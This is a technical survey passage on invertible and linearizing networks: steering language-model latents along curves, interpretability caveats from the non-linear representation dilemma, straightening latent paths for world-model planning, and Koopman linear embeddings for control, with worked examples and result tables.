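Style transfer redraws a photograph in the manner of a painting. For this task, g₁ and g₂ stayed fixed and each style had its own matrix. The system was trained to imitate an existing style-transfer network. A weighted average of two matrices blended their styles. This is the application closest to steering, since one number controls how much of each style appears, but the evidence consists of example pictures.

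The design could still learn ordinary tasks with a matrix in the middle. A Linearizer recognised 40 facial attributes, such as glasses and blond hair, with 87.6% accuracy, compared with 86.1% for a standard image network. In weather forecasting, its error at the shortest range was 0.167, between the 0.159 and 0.247 of two specialised models.

### Dropping the need for equal dimensions

Some of the same researchers later removed the requirement that g keep every dimension. In *Surjective Pseudo-Invertible Neural Networks* (Ehrlich, Arad and colleagues, 2026), the coupling layer outputs only y₂ and discards the unchanged half. To go backwards, another network r estimates the missing x₁ from y₂, and the layer then solves for x₂ as before.

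In the earlier example, the input (2, 1) now gives just 11. Suppose r predicts x₁ = 1. Then s = 2 and t = 3, so x₂ = (11 − 3)/2 = 4. The result, (1, 4), differs from the original input but also encodes to 4 × 2 + 3 = 11. Decoding and then re-encoding always returns the same code, whatever r predicts. The proof of linearity needs only this property, so it still holds, and the matrix can work on far fewer numbers.

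Ehrlich and colleagues compared the two designs as generators of 64-by-64-pixel faces:

| Measurement | Linearizer | Pseudo-invertible version |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions the matrix acts on | 12,288 | 128 |
| FID, 100 separate steps | 127 | 110.4 |
| FID, 100 steps collapsed into one | 131 | 124.5 |
| FID, 1,000 steps collapsed into one | 123 | 113.2 |
| Parameters that produce Aₜ | 101.5 million | 1.7 million |
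| All parameters | 102.4 million | 74.0 million |
| Time to compute B | 6.21 s | 0.14 s |
| Time per image | 0.55 ms | 0.34 ms |

They attribute the better images to the smaller number of dimensions, but the larger networks around the matrix could by themselves explain the improvement. Excluding the parameters that produce Aₜ, the new model has 72.3 million parameters, about 80 times the Linearizer's 0.9 million. The smaller matrix and the shorter time needed to compute B are clearer gains.

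The choice of r also matters more than the proof suggests. In a separate test, Ehrlich and colleagues used the same kind of network to guide an image generator and made r always output zero. The algebraic guarantee still held, but the images drifted in colour, turned black or filled with noise.

### Straight steps that become curved edits

These designs build the matrix into the network from the start. An invertible network can also be added to a finished model, which makes it possible to steer along curves. Nguyen and Le (2026), in *Beyond Linear Activation Steering*, do this with a method called INNSteer. They train a small invertible network φ to map a language model's latent vectors into a space where examples with and without a behaviour are easier to control with a straight step. To steer, they map a latent vector h into the new space, add a fixed vector v, and map the result back:

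h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) + αv).

For example, let φ(h₁, h₂) = (h₁, h₂ − h₁²) be a coupling layer with two coordinates, which flattens the parabola h₂ = h₁² into a straight line, and let v = (1, 0) and α = 1. φ maps (0, 0) to itself, adding αv gives (1, 0), and φ⁻¹ maps that to (1, 1). Repeating the edit from (1, 1) leads to (2, 4), a change of (1, 3) in the original space, while the same edit takes (−1, 1) to (0, 0), a change of (1, −1). An ordinary steering vector adds the same amount everywhere, so repeated steps would soon move the point off the parabola.

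This could help with the behaviours that Braun found hard to steer, where the direction of change was inconsistent across examples. A curved edit can follow those directions if they vary smoothly with the starting point, but if they vary because the model has no stable representation of the behaviour, there is no curve for φ to straighten.

Nguyen and Le tested INNSteer on refusal, hallucination, six behavioural traits and safety, using language models of several families and sizes. They report that it consistently controlled behaviour better than ordinary steering vectors and other nonlinear methods, while the text stayed largely fluent. The comparison with nonlinear methods is more informative, because φ has many more parameters than a single steering vector and so should fit the training examples better.

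### Why this linearity is cheap

Being linear under learned operations rules out very little. Every invertible function f is a Linearizer. If g₁ leaves its input unchanged, A is the identity matrix, and g₂ is the inverse of f, then g₂⁻¹(A g₁(x)) = f(x). We learn nothing new about f from this, because g₂ contains the whole function.

Berman and colleagues prove that a Linearizer can also fit any finite set of examples as closely as desired if the inputs have at least two dimensions. In their construction, g₁ moves the inputs to the points 1, 2, 3 and so on along a line, A maps that line to a line in the output space, and g₂⁻¹ moves each point to the required output. The same argument works for randomly shuffled outputs. One limit of the design is that it cannot send exactly three inputs to the zero of the output space, because the inputs sent there must form a subspace. However, the additional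 inputs sent to zero can lie far from any real data.

Different matrices can also give the same function, so we may learn less about the function from A than we expect. In the squaring example, A = 2. If we change g₂ to half the logarithm, its inverse becomes exp(2z), and A = 1 gives the same function x² with a different singular value. Berman and colleagues point out that when the two invertible networks differ, they can absorb everything in A except its rank. The eigenvalues of A are more meaningful when both sides share one g. For example, squaring has slope 2 at its fixed point x = 1, and no smooth change of coordinates alters that slope.

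An edit that changes one coordinate in the new space need not be selective either. In the parabola example, suppose h₁ measures anger and h₂ measures politeness. Moving from (1, 1) to (2, 4) changes only one of the new coordinates but raises politeness by 3. Adding (1, 0) in the original space would leave politeness unchanged. Each edit is a straight step in one of the two coordinate systems, so linearity alone is no reason to prefer one edit over the other.

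Experiments in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) show how much a flexible map can do. The paper studies tests of whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. One task uses sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm stores only whether the giver was named first or second, then picks the other person.

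To test this, the researchers map the latent vector through an invertible φ and replace a few of the resulting coordinates with those from another sentence. They then map the vector back through the inverse of φ and run the rest of the network. If the other sentence has the opposite name order, the answer should change from "Juana" to "Kristi". They train φ to make such swaps work, then measure how often the swaps work on new sentences.

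With a flexible nonlinear φ, the swaps worked 100% of the time in language models with random weights, which could not do the task. When φ could only rotate or reflect the space, the swaps worked nearly every time only in the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues also prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some invertible map matches the two. Their experiments show that training can find such a map and that it can work on new inputs, though the theorem guarantees neither.

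INNSteer's results therefore don't establish that language models represent behaviours along curves, because φ may have supplied some of the structure. This may not matter to someone who only wants to change the behaviour, as long as the edit works on new prompts. But the complexity of φ is worth reporting along with the result, because a shallow map that works is better evidence of structure in the model than a deep one. In a 410-million-parameter model, Sutter and colleagues needed an eight-layer φ for near-perfect swaps throughout training, but one or two layers were enough by the end.

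### What gives the directions meaning

The design doesn't determine what a direction represents, so the training has to. One common objective is to make the new codes follow a standard Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) describes an invertible network trained this way and attached to a frozen text autoencoder. The resulting space is convenient for sampling and interpolation. But a standard Gaussian is unchanged by rotation, so the objective is met equally well whether sentiment lies along the first axis or is spread across ten.

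Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, met this problem in an early forerunner of INNSteer for images, and added pairs of pictures that share a concept. Their invertible network divides the code into parts, one for each concept and one for everything else. For a pair a and b that share concept F, the loss includes

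‖b_F − σa_F‖² / (1 − σ²) + Σ ‖b_k‖² over the other parts k,

where σ is between 0 and 1. Suppose σ = 0.9 and part F has one coordinate, with a value of 1 for the first picture. A value of 0.9 for the second picture costs nothing, while −1 costs 1.9²/0.19 = 19. The other parts have no reason to match, so the loss rewards the network for keeping the shared concept in part F and everything else out of it. A further term stops the network from lowering the loss by shrinking all the codes.

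On coloured handwritten digits, Esser and colleagues could swap the digit part of two codes and keep the colour, or swap the colour and keep the digit. Straight paths in the new space decoded to plausible images, while those in the original space decoded to images that looked like double exposures. The researchers also showed that a user can define a concept with two sketches, which their method uses to generate the training pairs. However, this loss fixes only which part of the code holds a concept. Rotating the coordinates within that part doesn't change the loss, so the loss doesn't determine a direction for any particular digit.

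Ehrlich and colleagues used labels to train a pseudo-invertible network to score faces on 40 attributes, so that each output coordinate stands for one attribute, such as glasses or hats. They then used the network to guide an existing image generator towards a full set of 40 scores. Over 6,000 images, the output of a separately trained classifier matched the requested attributes 87.9% of the time. A rival method, which follows the gradient of an ordinary classifier, achieved 73.0% to 83.7%, depending on its settings, and its images were less realistic. On a broader set of photographs, the rival method had the higher match rate (up to 71.6%, against 49%), but Ehrlich and colleagues found that many of its images were classified as matches without showing the requested object.

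To add only glasses, they request a higher glasses score at each step and unchanged scores for the other 39 attributes. This makes the edit selective only among attributes that have labels, and the selectivity depends on how accurate the scores are. They show sample pictures of these single-attribute edits but don't measure the side effects.

Berman and colleagues provide a small check on what the linear core contributes by itself. They trained Linearizers to copy three encoders that separated properties of simple shapes, such as size and position. On one standard measure of separation, the originals scored 0.49, 0.64 and 0.83, and the copies scored 0.49, 0.64 and 0.80. This result fits the view that the separation comes from the training objective, although a large improvement was unlikely because the copies had to reproduce the originals' codes.

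## Training world models so that states follow straighter paths

The methods described so far change what a single code means or how it is decoded. A planner works with sequences of codes, because it has to find a series of actions predicted to lead to a goal. In 2026, researchers began training world models with penalties that straighten these sequences, and they measured directly whether planning improved.

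### Planning inside a world model

The models in this section are joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict the next latent vector rather than the next image. The encoder turns the current image into a latent state z(0) and a picture of the goal into z*. Running the predictor K times, with one action u each time, predicts where K actions lead. The planner looks for the actions that minimise

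C = ‖z(K) − z*‖².

Gradient descent starts from an arbitrary plan, calculates how the cost changes with each action, and moves every action slightly downhill:

u(t) ← u(t) − η ∂C/∂u(t).

Gradient-based planning needs few runs of the predictor, but it stops at any plan that no small change can improve, even if a very different plan would be better. Sampling methods search more widely. The cross-entropy method (CEM) draws random plans from a bell-shaped distribution, keeps those with the lowest cost, and draws the next batch from a distribution with the same average and spread as the plans it kept. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) averages all the plans, weighting each by exp(−C/τ), where C is the plan's cost and τ is a temperature. A low temperature gives nearly all the weight to the best plans. Suppose a plan is a single number, its cost is its squared distance from 3, and the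 planner tries 0, 1, 2 and 3. If CEM keeps the best two plans, it centers its next batch on 2.5. MPPI moves to 2.7 if τ is 1, but only to 1.8 if τ is 10.

*Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) found that CEM, which samples plans, needed at least 200 plans in each of 10 rounds to work well, and that this took about ten times as long as gradient descent. But gradient descent is sensitive to how it chooses its step sizes. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) compared planners on PushT, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. CEM succeeded in 96% of trials, basic gradient descent in 26%, and Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size separately for each number it optimizes, in 84%.

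Replanning, or model predictive control, means carrying out only the first part of a plan, then taking a new image and planning again. This corrects errors as they appear, so a poor latent space does less harm than when the whole plan is carried out without correction.

### Latent distance and walking distance

All these planners minimise straight-line distance in the latent space, which is misleading when the available paths bend. Consider a U-shaped maze whose arms are three units long and one unit apart, and an encoder that returns the agent's position. If the agent starts at the top of one arm and the goal is at the top of the other, the latent distance between them is 1, but the walk is 7 units long. To get there, the agent must first walk to the bottom of its arm, which raises the latent distance to √10, or about 3.2. Gradient descent is therefore likely to leave the agent pressed against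 the wall. If the encoder laid the corridor out as a straight line, the distance would start at 7 and fall with every step. The length of the shortest route the agent can take is called the geodesic distance, and straightening is meant to bring latent distance closer to it.

Wang and colleagues trace the idea to work on video and human vision. Goroshin, Mathieu and LeCun penalised the curvature of latent paths in *Learning to Linearize under Uncertainty* (2015) so that video representations would change almost linearly. Hénaff, Goris and Simoncelli proposed in *Perceptual Straightening of Natural Videos* (2019) that the visual system turns natural videos into straighter internal paths. Straight paths are easy to extrapolate because the next step resembles the last one. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had previously studied how straightening affects world models and planning.

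### A penalty on turning

Three consecutive latent states give two steps, v(t) = z(t+1) − z(t) and v(t+1) = z(t+2) − z(t+1). The penalty of Wang and colleagues is 1 minus the straightness:

L_curv = 1 − v(t) · v(t+1) / (‖v(t)‖ ‖v(t+1)‖).

The penalty is 0 when the path continues straight, 1 when it turns at a right angle, and 2 when it reverses. Suppose the three states are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The steps are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the penalty is 1. If training moves the middle state to (0.6, 0.4), the steps become (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). Their cosine similarity is 0.48/0.52 = 0.92, so the penalty falls to 1 − 0.92 = 0.08. The end points stay fixed, but the path between them shortens from 2 to 1.44. The straight-line distance between them, 1.41, was 71% of the path's length and is now 98%.

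The penalty doesn't depend on the lengths of the steps, unlike the older smoothness penalty ‖z(t+1) − z(t)‖². Shrinking the whole latent space tenfold divides the smoothness penalty by 100 but doesn't change the angles between steps. On PushT, Wang and colleagues found no benefit from the smoothness penalty or from a contrastive loss, which pulls together states that are close in time and pushes the others apart.

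The complete training loss is

L = ‖ẑ(t+1) − z(t+1)‖² + λL_curv,

where ẑ is the prediction and λ is usually 0.1. Some of their models keep a grid of latent vectors, one for each patch of the image. There they straighten a learned 128-number summary of the grid, because the vector for a single patch can change abruptly as an object passes through it.

No encoder can bring the penalty to zero on every path. If the agent walks around a square and returns to its starting point, the encoder maps the same image to the same latent state. The steps in latent space must then add up to zero, so they cannot all point the same way.

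### Preventing collapse

A JEPA can reduce its prediction error to zero by giving every image the same latent vector. This failure, called representation collapse, makes the predictions useless for planning because every plan appears to reach the goal. The straightness penalty does not prevent collapse and may encourage partial collapse. If all the states lie on one line and the agent always moves along it in the same direction, every path is perfectly straight, but the latent state can represent only one quantity.

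Wang and colleagues prevent collapse with a stop-gradient. They treat the target z(t+1) as a constant when calculating weight updates, so training moves the prediction towards the target but not the target towards the prediction. Collapse is still possible in theory, though the method worked in their experiments. In some of their models, most of the encoder is also a frozen image network, DINOv2, and only a small projector is trained.

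LeWorldModel, by Maes and colleagues, instead uses a regulariser called SIGReg. It projects a batch of latent vectors onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the values along each direction are from a standard bell curve. If all the vectors were identical, each projection would give a single repeated value, and the penalty would be large. The training loss contains only this term and the prediction error.

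### What the conditioning theorem guarantees

Wang and colleagues also prove that straightness helps gradient descent, assuming the latent states follow the linear rule z(t+1) = A z(t) + B u(t). They measure departure from straightness as ε = ‖A − I‖, the largest factor by which A − I can stretch a vector. When ε is zero, each step changes the state by exactly B u(t), so repeating an action gives a straight path.

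The final state depends on the actions through the matrix J = (Aᴷ⁻¹B, …, AB, B), whose rank determines which states are reachable. How quickly gradient descent finds the right actions depends on a related matrix, the controllability Gramian:

W = JJᵀ = BBᵀ + ABBᵀAᵀ + … + Aᴷ⁻¹BBᵀ(Aᵀ)ᴷ⁻¹.

The eigenvalues of W measure how strongly the actions can move the final state in different directions. The ratio of the largest to the smallest is the condition number κ(W). If it is 1, the cost is shaped like a round bowl, and the downhill direction points straight at the bottom. If it is large, the cost is shaped like a long, narrow valley, and gradient descent makes slow progress along the floor. The theorem gives the limit

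κ(W) ≤ κ(B)² × [(1 + ε)/(1 − ε)]^(2(K−1)),

where κ(B) is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of B. Take κ(B) = 1 and K = 5, the horizon in most of their experiments. The bound is then (1.1/0.9)⁸, or about 5, for ε = 0.1, and (1.3/0.7)⁸, or about 141, for ε = 0.3. With the best fixed step size, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error by at most (κ − 1)/(κ + 1). Removing 99% of the error therefore takes up to 12 steps when κ is 5 and about 325 when κ is 141.

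These figures exaggerate the benefit. An earlier line of the same proof gives a tighter bound, the ratio of the sums of (1 + ε)²ᵏ and (1 − ε)²ᵏ over k from 0 to K − 1. For K = 5, this bound is 2.2 when ε is 0.1 and 9.7 when ε is 0.3. It cannot be improved, because a system in which B is the identity and A has 1.1 and 0.9 on its diagonal reaches 2.2 exactly. At a condition number of 9.7, gradient descent needs at most 23 steps, and the planner in the experiments was allowed 100. Straightening would therefore make little difference to a five-step plan in a linear model with a good B. It would matter more for longer plans, since at K = 20 the condition number can reach about 41 even when ε is 0.1.

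Good conditioning also does not require straight paths. If A rotates the state by a quarter turn at every step and B is the identity, the path bends at right angles. But rotation preserves lengths, so W is K times the identity and its condition number is 1.

Reducing the penalty also does not guarantee a small ε. When the action and step length are constant, multiplying a step by A − I gives a vector √(2(1 − straightness)) times as long. Keeping this factor below 0.1 requires a straightness above 0.995, or a turn of less than 6 degrees per step, and even then the limit holds only in directions that the training paths visit. The most serious limitation is that the theorem assumes linear dynamics, which only models built to be exactly linear are sure to have. Under this assumption the cost is bowl-shaped, with no dead ends, so the theorem cannot explain how straightening would free an agent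 stuck against the wall of a U-shaped maze.

### Results in four environments

Wang and colleagues tested the penalty on PushT and three navigation tasks. One navigation task, Wall, has two rooms joined by a narrow door. The other two are mazes, one U-shaped and one larger, where the agent has momentum. Each goal was at most 25 actions away, and each prediction covered five actions. They compared their models with DINO-WM, an earlier world model that plans with frozen DINOv2 features. The table gives success rates for planning by gradient descent in models that keep a grid of latent vectors. The number before each slash is the rate with a single plan, and the number after it is the rate with replanning.

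| Environment | DINO-WM | Trained projector, no penalty | Trained projector, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 53% / 77% | 80% / 91% | 91% / 100% |
| U-shaped maze | 35% / 81% | 44% / 81% | 94% / 100% |
| Larger maze | 41% / 77% | 72% / 97% | 83% / 99% |
| PushT | 56% / 66% | 70% / 79% | 77% / 85% |

The penalty helped most in the U-shaped maze, where straight-line distance is most misleading, raising the success rate of a single plan from 44% to 94%. In the other three environments, it added 7 to 11 points. Averaged over all four, single-plan success was 46% for DINO-WM, 66.5% with a trained projector, and 86% with both the projector and the penalty, so about half of the improvement came from training the projector. Wang and colleagues attribute much of that half to implicit straightening. The prediction loss favours states whose changes are easy to predict, which makes most paths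 straighter even without the penalty. This straightening was weakest in the U-shaped maze, where the projector alone also helped least.

The models in the table were not all trained at the same learning rate. Training without the penalty went badly at the normal rate, so the researchers reduced it tenfold for those models. Training without the penalty went even worse for an image network trained from scratch with a grid of latent vectors. Its single plans succeeded in 1% of trials in Wall without the penalty and 85% with it, but this difference seems to come more from preventing failed training than from improving planning. The comparison is fairer for the same kind of network with one latent vector for the whole image, because it used the same learning rate with and without the penalty. For that network, the penalty raised single-plan success by 28 percentage points in Wall, 19 in PushT,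 6 in the larger maze and 5 in the U-shaped one.

CEM gained less than gradient descent. With the projector, CEM's average success rose from 83% to 90%, although it fell from 93% to 87% in the larger maze. The gap between the two planners shrank from 16 points to 4. One would expect this if straightening mainly makes good plans easier to find, since CEM's broad search was already finding many of them.

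The penalty didn't help when the projector compressed the DINOv2 features into a single vector. PushT plans succeeded in 2% of trials with or without the penalty, and success with replanning fell from 11% to 9%. DINOv2's own summary vector did better, at 19% and 28%, so the projector had probably lost information about the block that straightening could not restore.

Results were also mixed for goals 50 actions away. On PushT with replanning, success went from 27% to 24% with the projector and from 29% to 33% with the network trained from scratch. In the larger maze, success rose from 72% to 88% and from 48% to 99%, respectively. Small prediction errors build up over a long plan, and a straighter space doesn't correct them. In some PushT failures, the predicted images no longer matched the simulator's. Adding the distance between the straightened summaries to the objective the planner minimizes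 raised PushT success to 33% and 36%.

Wang and colleagues tested whether latent distances reflected movement rather than appearance by building a maze in which touching the right-hand wall transports the agent to the left side. With the penalty, latent distances came closer to the number of steps needed, and in one example the planner used the shortcut. But the transport works in only one direction, while the cost function ‖z − z′‖ is the same in both, so no latent space can make it match the step counts exactly.

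### Straight paths without a penalty

LeWorldModel's training loss has no term that rewards straightness, yet its latent paths on PushT became steadily straighter during training. They ended up straighter than those of PLDM, an earlier model trained with a smoothness penalty. Maes and colleagues suggest this happens because SIGReg controls how latent states are distributed at each moment but not how they change over time, which allows the prediction loss to make successive steps alike. They measured straightness only on PushT.

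In *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning*, Fu and Ning (2026) repeated the measurement in four environments, with and without Wang and colleagues' penalty. In Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must reach a target position. TwoRooms resembles Wall. The success rates are for gradient descent.

| Environment | Straightness without penalty | Straightness with penalty | Success without penalty | Success with penalty |
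|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 0.55 | 0.61 | 85% | 83% |
| Cube | 0.26 | 0.67 | 59% | 65% |
| TwoRooms | −0.34 | −0.17 | 41% | 65% |
| Reacher | −0.05 | 0.00 | 77% | 81% |

Paths clearly straighten on their own in PushT and do so more weakly in Cube. In TwoRooms, successive steps point more backwards than forwards. The amount of straightening also poorly predicts how much planning improves. Planning improved most in TwoRooms, although the paths there were still far from straight, while a much larger change in straightness in Cube improved planning by only 6 points. None of these straightness values is near the 0.995 that the theorem requires for an ε of 0.1, so something else must explain the gains.

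### Paths that ought to turn

An agent that moves right and then up has turned, and its latent path should show this. The linear model makes the problem precise. Subtracting the rule for one step from the rule for the next gives

v(t+1) − v(t) = (A − I)v(t) + B(u(t+1) − u(t)).

The straightness penalty reduces both terms on the right. The first is bending that occurs even when the action stays the same, and is the part that should be removed according to the theorem. The second is bending caused by a change of action, which the planner relies on to tell actions apart.

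Straightening can therefore make planning harder. Suppose the encoder returns the agent's position (x, y). A and B are then both the identity, and the condition number is 1, the best possible, but a move right followed by a move up has a penalty of 1. An encoder that returns (x + y, (x − y)/2) turns the same moves into the steps (1, ½) and (1, −½), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6, so the penalty falls to 0.4. If the training data contain many turns from right to up and few from right to down, training will favour this skewed encoder, even though its condition number is 4.

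Fu and Ning propose to match angles instead. Their loss, Control-Geometry Straightening (CGS), takes a few consecutive moves and compares every pair t and s:

L_CGS = average of [cos(v(t), v(s)) − cos(u(t), u(s))]².

Identical actions should give parallel latent steps, opposite actions opposite steps, and perpendicular actions perpendicular steps. In the example, the loss is 0 for the plain encoder and 0.36 for the skewed one. When consecutive actions point the same way, the loss for that pair is (1 − cos(v(t), v(t+1)))², the square of the straightness penalty.

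Fu and Ning analyse the loss for linear dynamics, assuming that all actions have the same length, that all latent steps have the same length, and that the data cover every combination of state and action directions. The loss is then zero only if A = I and BᵀB is a multiple of the identity. Actions of the same length therefore move the latent state the same distance, whatever their direction. This makes κ(B) = 1, which removes the factor κ(B)² that straightening alone leaves in the bound of Wang and colleagues. Fu and Ning derive faster convergence for MPPI and CEM as well as for gradient descent.

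### Gains from matching angles

Fu and Ning added each penalty to LeWorldModel. The table gives success rates in the order no penalty / straightness penalty / CGS. The sampling planners tried 128 plans in each of 30 rounds.

| Environment | MPPI | CEM | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 64 / 65 / 77% | 89 / 87 / 92% | 85 / 83 / 89% |
| Cube | 59 / 75 / 79% | 63 / 73 / 77% | 59 / 65 / 71% |
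| TwoRooms | 92 / 97 / 97% | 77 / 97 / 95% | 41 / 65 / 71% |
| Reacher | 65 / 64 / 67% | 83 / 81 / 81% | 77 / 81 / 82% |

Across the twelve comparisons, the straightness penalty raised LeWorldModel's success rate by an average of 6.6 points, and CGS raised it by another 3.7. The largest advantage of CGS over straightening was 12.6 points, for MPPI on PushT. Many of the other differences are small relative to the uncertainty. Each success rate comes from 150 trials, so the standard error is about 3 points at a rate of 80%, and the researchers trained only one network for each method and environment. Extra sampling did not make up for a worse latent space on Cube. With 256 plans per round, MPPI reached 64% without a penalty and 83% with CGS.

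There is also evidence from PushT that the loss works as intended. A linear function of the latent step explained 81% of the variance in the agent's movement without a penalty, 83% with straightening and 90% with CGS.

CGS depends on actions having similar effects wherever the agent is. On Reacher they don't, because the same turning force moves the fingertip in different directions depending on the arm's position. Fu and Ning found that the action alone explained none of the variance in the fingertip's movement, while adding the arm's state raised this to 98%. When they matched latent steps to measured changes in the joint angles instead of to the actions, gradient descent improved from 82% to 85%. When the model also received recent images and actions, matching actions gave 91% and matching joint angles gave 94%, compared with 84% without any penalty. Matching joint angles requires having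 them during training, and a dataset of images and actions may not include them. Even on Cube, Fu and Ning chose by hand which part of the action to match. They used only the arm's movement in space while the gripper was closed, although matching the full action also worked.

Fu and Ning also retested both penalties with DINOv2 features on the four tasks of Wang and colleagues. With a single vector per image, straightening lowered success on PushT for all three planners, from 63% to 47% for CEM, from 47% to 29% for MPPI and from 46% to 34% for gradient descent. CGS raised success to 67%, 57% and 57%, respectively. PushT with one projected vector was also the setting where Wang and colleagues saw no gain from straightening. A penalty on turning is likely to do harm in a task like this, where the agent must keep changing direction to get around a block.

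With a grid of latent vectors, neither penalty changed the success of gradient descent much. Straightening changed it by −1 to +6 points, and CGS by −1 to +5. In the U-shaped maze, the model without any penalty already succeeded in 94% of trials, which Wang and colleagues had achieved only with straightening. Fu and Ning allowed a second plan after the first 25 actions and gradually reduced the planner's step size, which may account for much of the difference. If so, part of the 50-point gain in that maze arose because the original planner got stuck easily, and a better planner can recover much of the gain without changing the latent space.

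## Learning latent dynamics that obey a linear equation

A latent path can be straight even when the latent dynamics are nonlinear, but much of control theory is about linear dynamics. For example, the conditioning theorem of Wang and colleagues assumes that the latent state follows z(t+1) = A z(t) + B u(t). Some researchers train networks so that their latent states follow this equation. A locally linear model has different matrices A and B near each state, while a globally linear model uses the same A and B for every state.

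A pendulum shows the difference between locally and globally linear models. Near the bottom of its swing, gravity pulls it back in proportion to its distance from the bottom, while near the top, gravity pushes it away in proportion to its distance from the top. A locally linear model can use a different matrix for each region, but a globally linear model must use the same matrix for both, so it needs coordinates beyond angle and speed.

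### Linear near each state

Watter, Springenberg and colleagues introduced an influential locally linear model in *Embed to Control* (2015), which controlled simulated systems such as a pendulum from images. Besides an encoder and a decoder, the model has a third network that outputs matrices for the current state:

z(t+1) = A(z(t)) z(t) + B(z(t)) u(t) + o(z(t)).

The training loss penalizes inaccurate images and any mismatch between the predicted latent state and the encoding of the next image. To plan, the controller guesses a series of actions, then repeatedly predicts the path they produce and uses the matrices along that path to improve them.

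The equation rules out very little. The offset o can be any function of the state, so a network could set A to zero and still produce strongly curved dynamics. The matrices help a planner only if they stay accurate a short distance away. Levine, Chow and colleagues therefore added a curvature penalty in *Prediction, Consistency, Curvature* (2020). If f(z, u) is the predicted next state and J₁ and J₂ are its derivatives with respect to z and u, the penalty is

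E‖f(z + δ, u + ε) − f(z, u) − J₁δ − J₂ε‖²,

where δ and ε are small random changes. For f = 3z + u the penalty is zero. For f = z² and a change of 0.1, the straight-line forecast misses by 0.01. Osipov's curvature penalty applies the same idea to a decoder. A low penalty makes each local forecast more reliable, but the planner must still recompute the matrices whenever the path changes.

### Adding coordinates until the rule is linear

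Some nonlinear systems become exactly linear in a larger space. Take a system without actions:

x₁(t+1) = 0.9 x₁(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.5 x₂(t) + x₁(t)².

The square makes the second line nonlinear. Now add a third coordinate, y = x₁². Because x₁ shrinks by a factor of 0.9 at each step, y shrinks by a factor of 0.81:

x₂(t+1) = 0.5 x₂(t) + y(t)

y(t+1) = 0.81 y(t).

All three coordinates now follow linear rules. Going from two coordinates to three in this way is called lifting. Starting from x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, x₂ goes to 1 and then to 0.5 + 0.81 = 1.31, exactly as in the original system.

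The mathematician Bernard Koopman described the general principle in 1931. For any function ψ of the state, let Kψ be the function that gives the value of ψ one step later, so that (Kψ)(x) = ψ(f(x)). K is linear even when f is nonlinear, since K(aψ₁ + bψ₂) = aKψ₁ + bKψ₂. But K acts on infinitely many functions. A finite matrix can replace it only if there is a finite set of functions whose next values are linear combinations of their current values, as is the case for x₁, x₂ and x₁².

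Many systems have no such set. If x(t+1) = x(t)², a state that starts at 2 goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. This is faster than exponential growth, which is the fastest a linear system with finitely many coordinates can grow. The logarithm of x does follow a linear rule, and the Linearizer uses this to handle squaring, but recovering x from its logarithm requires a nonlinear decoder.

### Why actions can break a lifting

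Suppose an action now pushes x₁, so that x₁(t+1) = 0.9 x₁(t) + u(t). The new coordinate becomes

y(t+1) = (0.9 x₁ + u)² = 0.81 y + 1.8 x₁u + u².

The term 1.8 x₁u is the main obstacle because it makes the action's effect on y depend on the state. Compared with no push, a push of 1 raises y by 2.8 when x₁ = 1 and lowers it by 0.8 when x₁ = −1. A constant B would change y by the same amount in both cases. If the action pushes x₂ instead, the lifting remains exact, with B = (0, 1, 0).

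A different choice of extra coordinates would not help, as Shang, Haseli and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Existence of Koopman Linear Embeddings for Controlled Nonlinear Systems*. Their argument starts from what a linear model predicts several steps ahead. If z(t+1) = A z(t) + B u(t) and the original state is a linear function of z, then the state after N steps is a function of the starting state plus a fixed matrix times the list of actions. Every future state must therefore depend linearly on every action. The system x(t+1) = x(t)² + u(t) passes this test for one step and fails it for two:

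x(2) = x⁴ + 2x²u(0) + u(0)² + u(1).

Under mild conditions on the system, they show that an exact linear lifting exists only if some linear change of coordinates splits the state into two parts, p and q, with

p(t+1) = C p(t) + g(q(t)) + D u(t)

q(t+1) = h(q(t)).

Actions can push p, which responds linearly, but all the nonlinearity must come from q, which actions cannot affect. The example has this form when the action pushes x₂, with p = x₂ and q = x₁. A finite-dimensional lifting also requires a finite set of functions of q that includes q and g(q), and whose next values can be predicted from their current values.

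This is a severe restriction for robotics, where engineers mostly want to control the nonlinear part. Shang and colleagues also prove that if a system has no exact lifting of this kind, even an infinite one, linear models cannot approximate it to arbitrary accuracy. Adding latent dimensions then cannot reduce the error below some positive bound. When the equations are known, engineers can use Shang and colleagues' symbolic procedure to check for the required structure before training a network. The theorem assumes that the original state is a linear function of z, and the case of a nonlinear decoder is still open.

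*Learning Control-Relevant Koopman Representations from Input-Output Trajectories* (Bartzioka and Khosravi, 2026) gives a matching condition for continuous time. The product J(x)g(x) must be the same at every x, where J(x) is the Jacobian of the lifting and g(x) is the direction in which an action pushes the original state. For y = x₁² and a push on x₁, the condition fails because the product is 2x₁, which varies with x₁.

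One remedy is a bilinear model, which adds terms that multiply actions by latent coordinates. It can represent the term 1.8 x₁u, but finding the best sequence of actions is then no longer a simple convex problem.

### What the training loss has to include

In the older approach, extended dynamic mode decomposition (EDMD), engineers choose the extra coordinates by hand, often powers and products of the state, and find A and B by least squares. A neural Koopman model learns the coordinates with an encoder E, usually together with A and B. Let ẑ(0) = E(x(0)) and ẑ(k+1) = A ẑ(k) + B u(k), and let D be the decoder. Most training losses combine some of these terms:

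| Loss | Formula |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | ‖D(E(x(0))) − x(0)‖² |
| Latent prediction | Σ ‖ẑ(k) − E(x(k))‖² over k = 1, …, T |
| Multi-step prediction | Σ ‖D(ẑ(k)) − x(k)‖² over k = 1, …, T |

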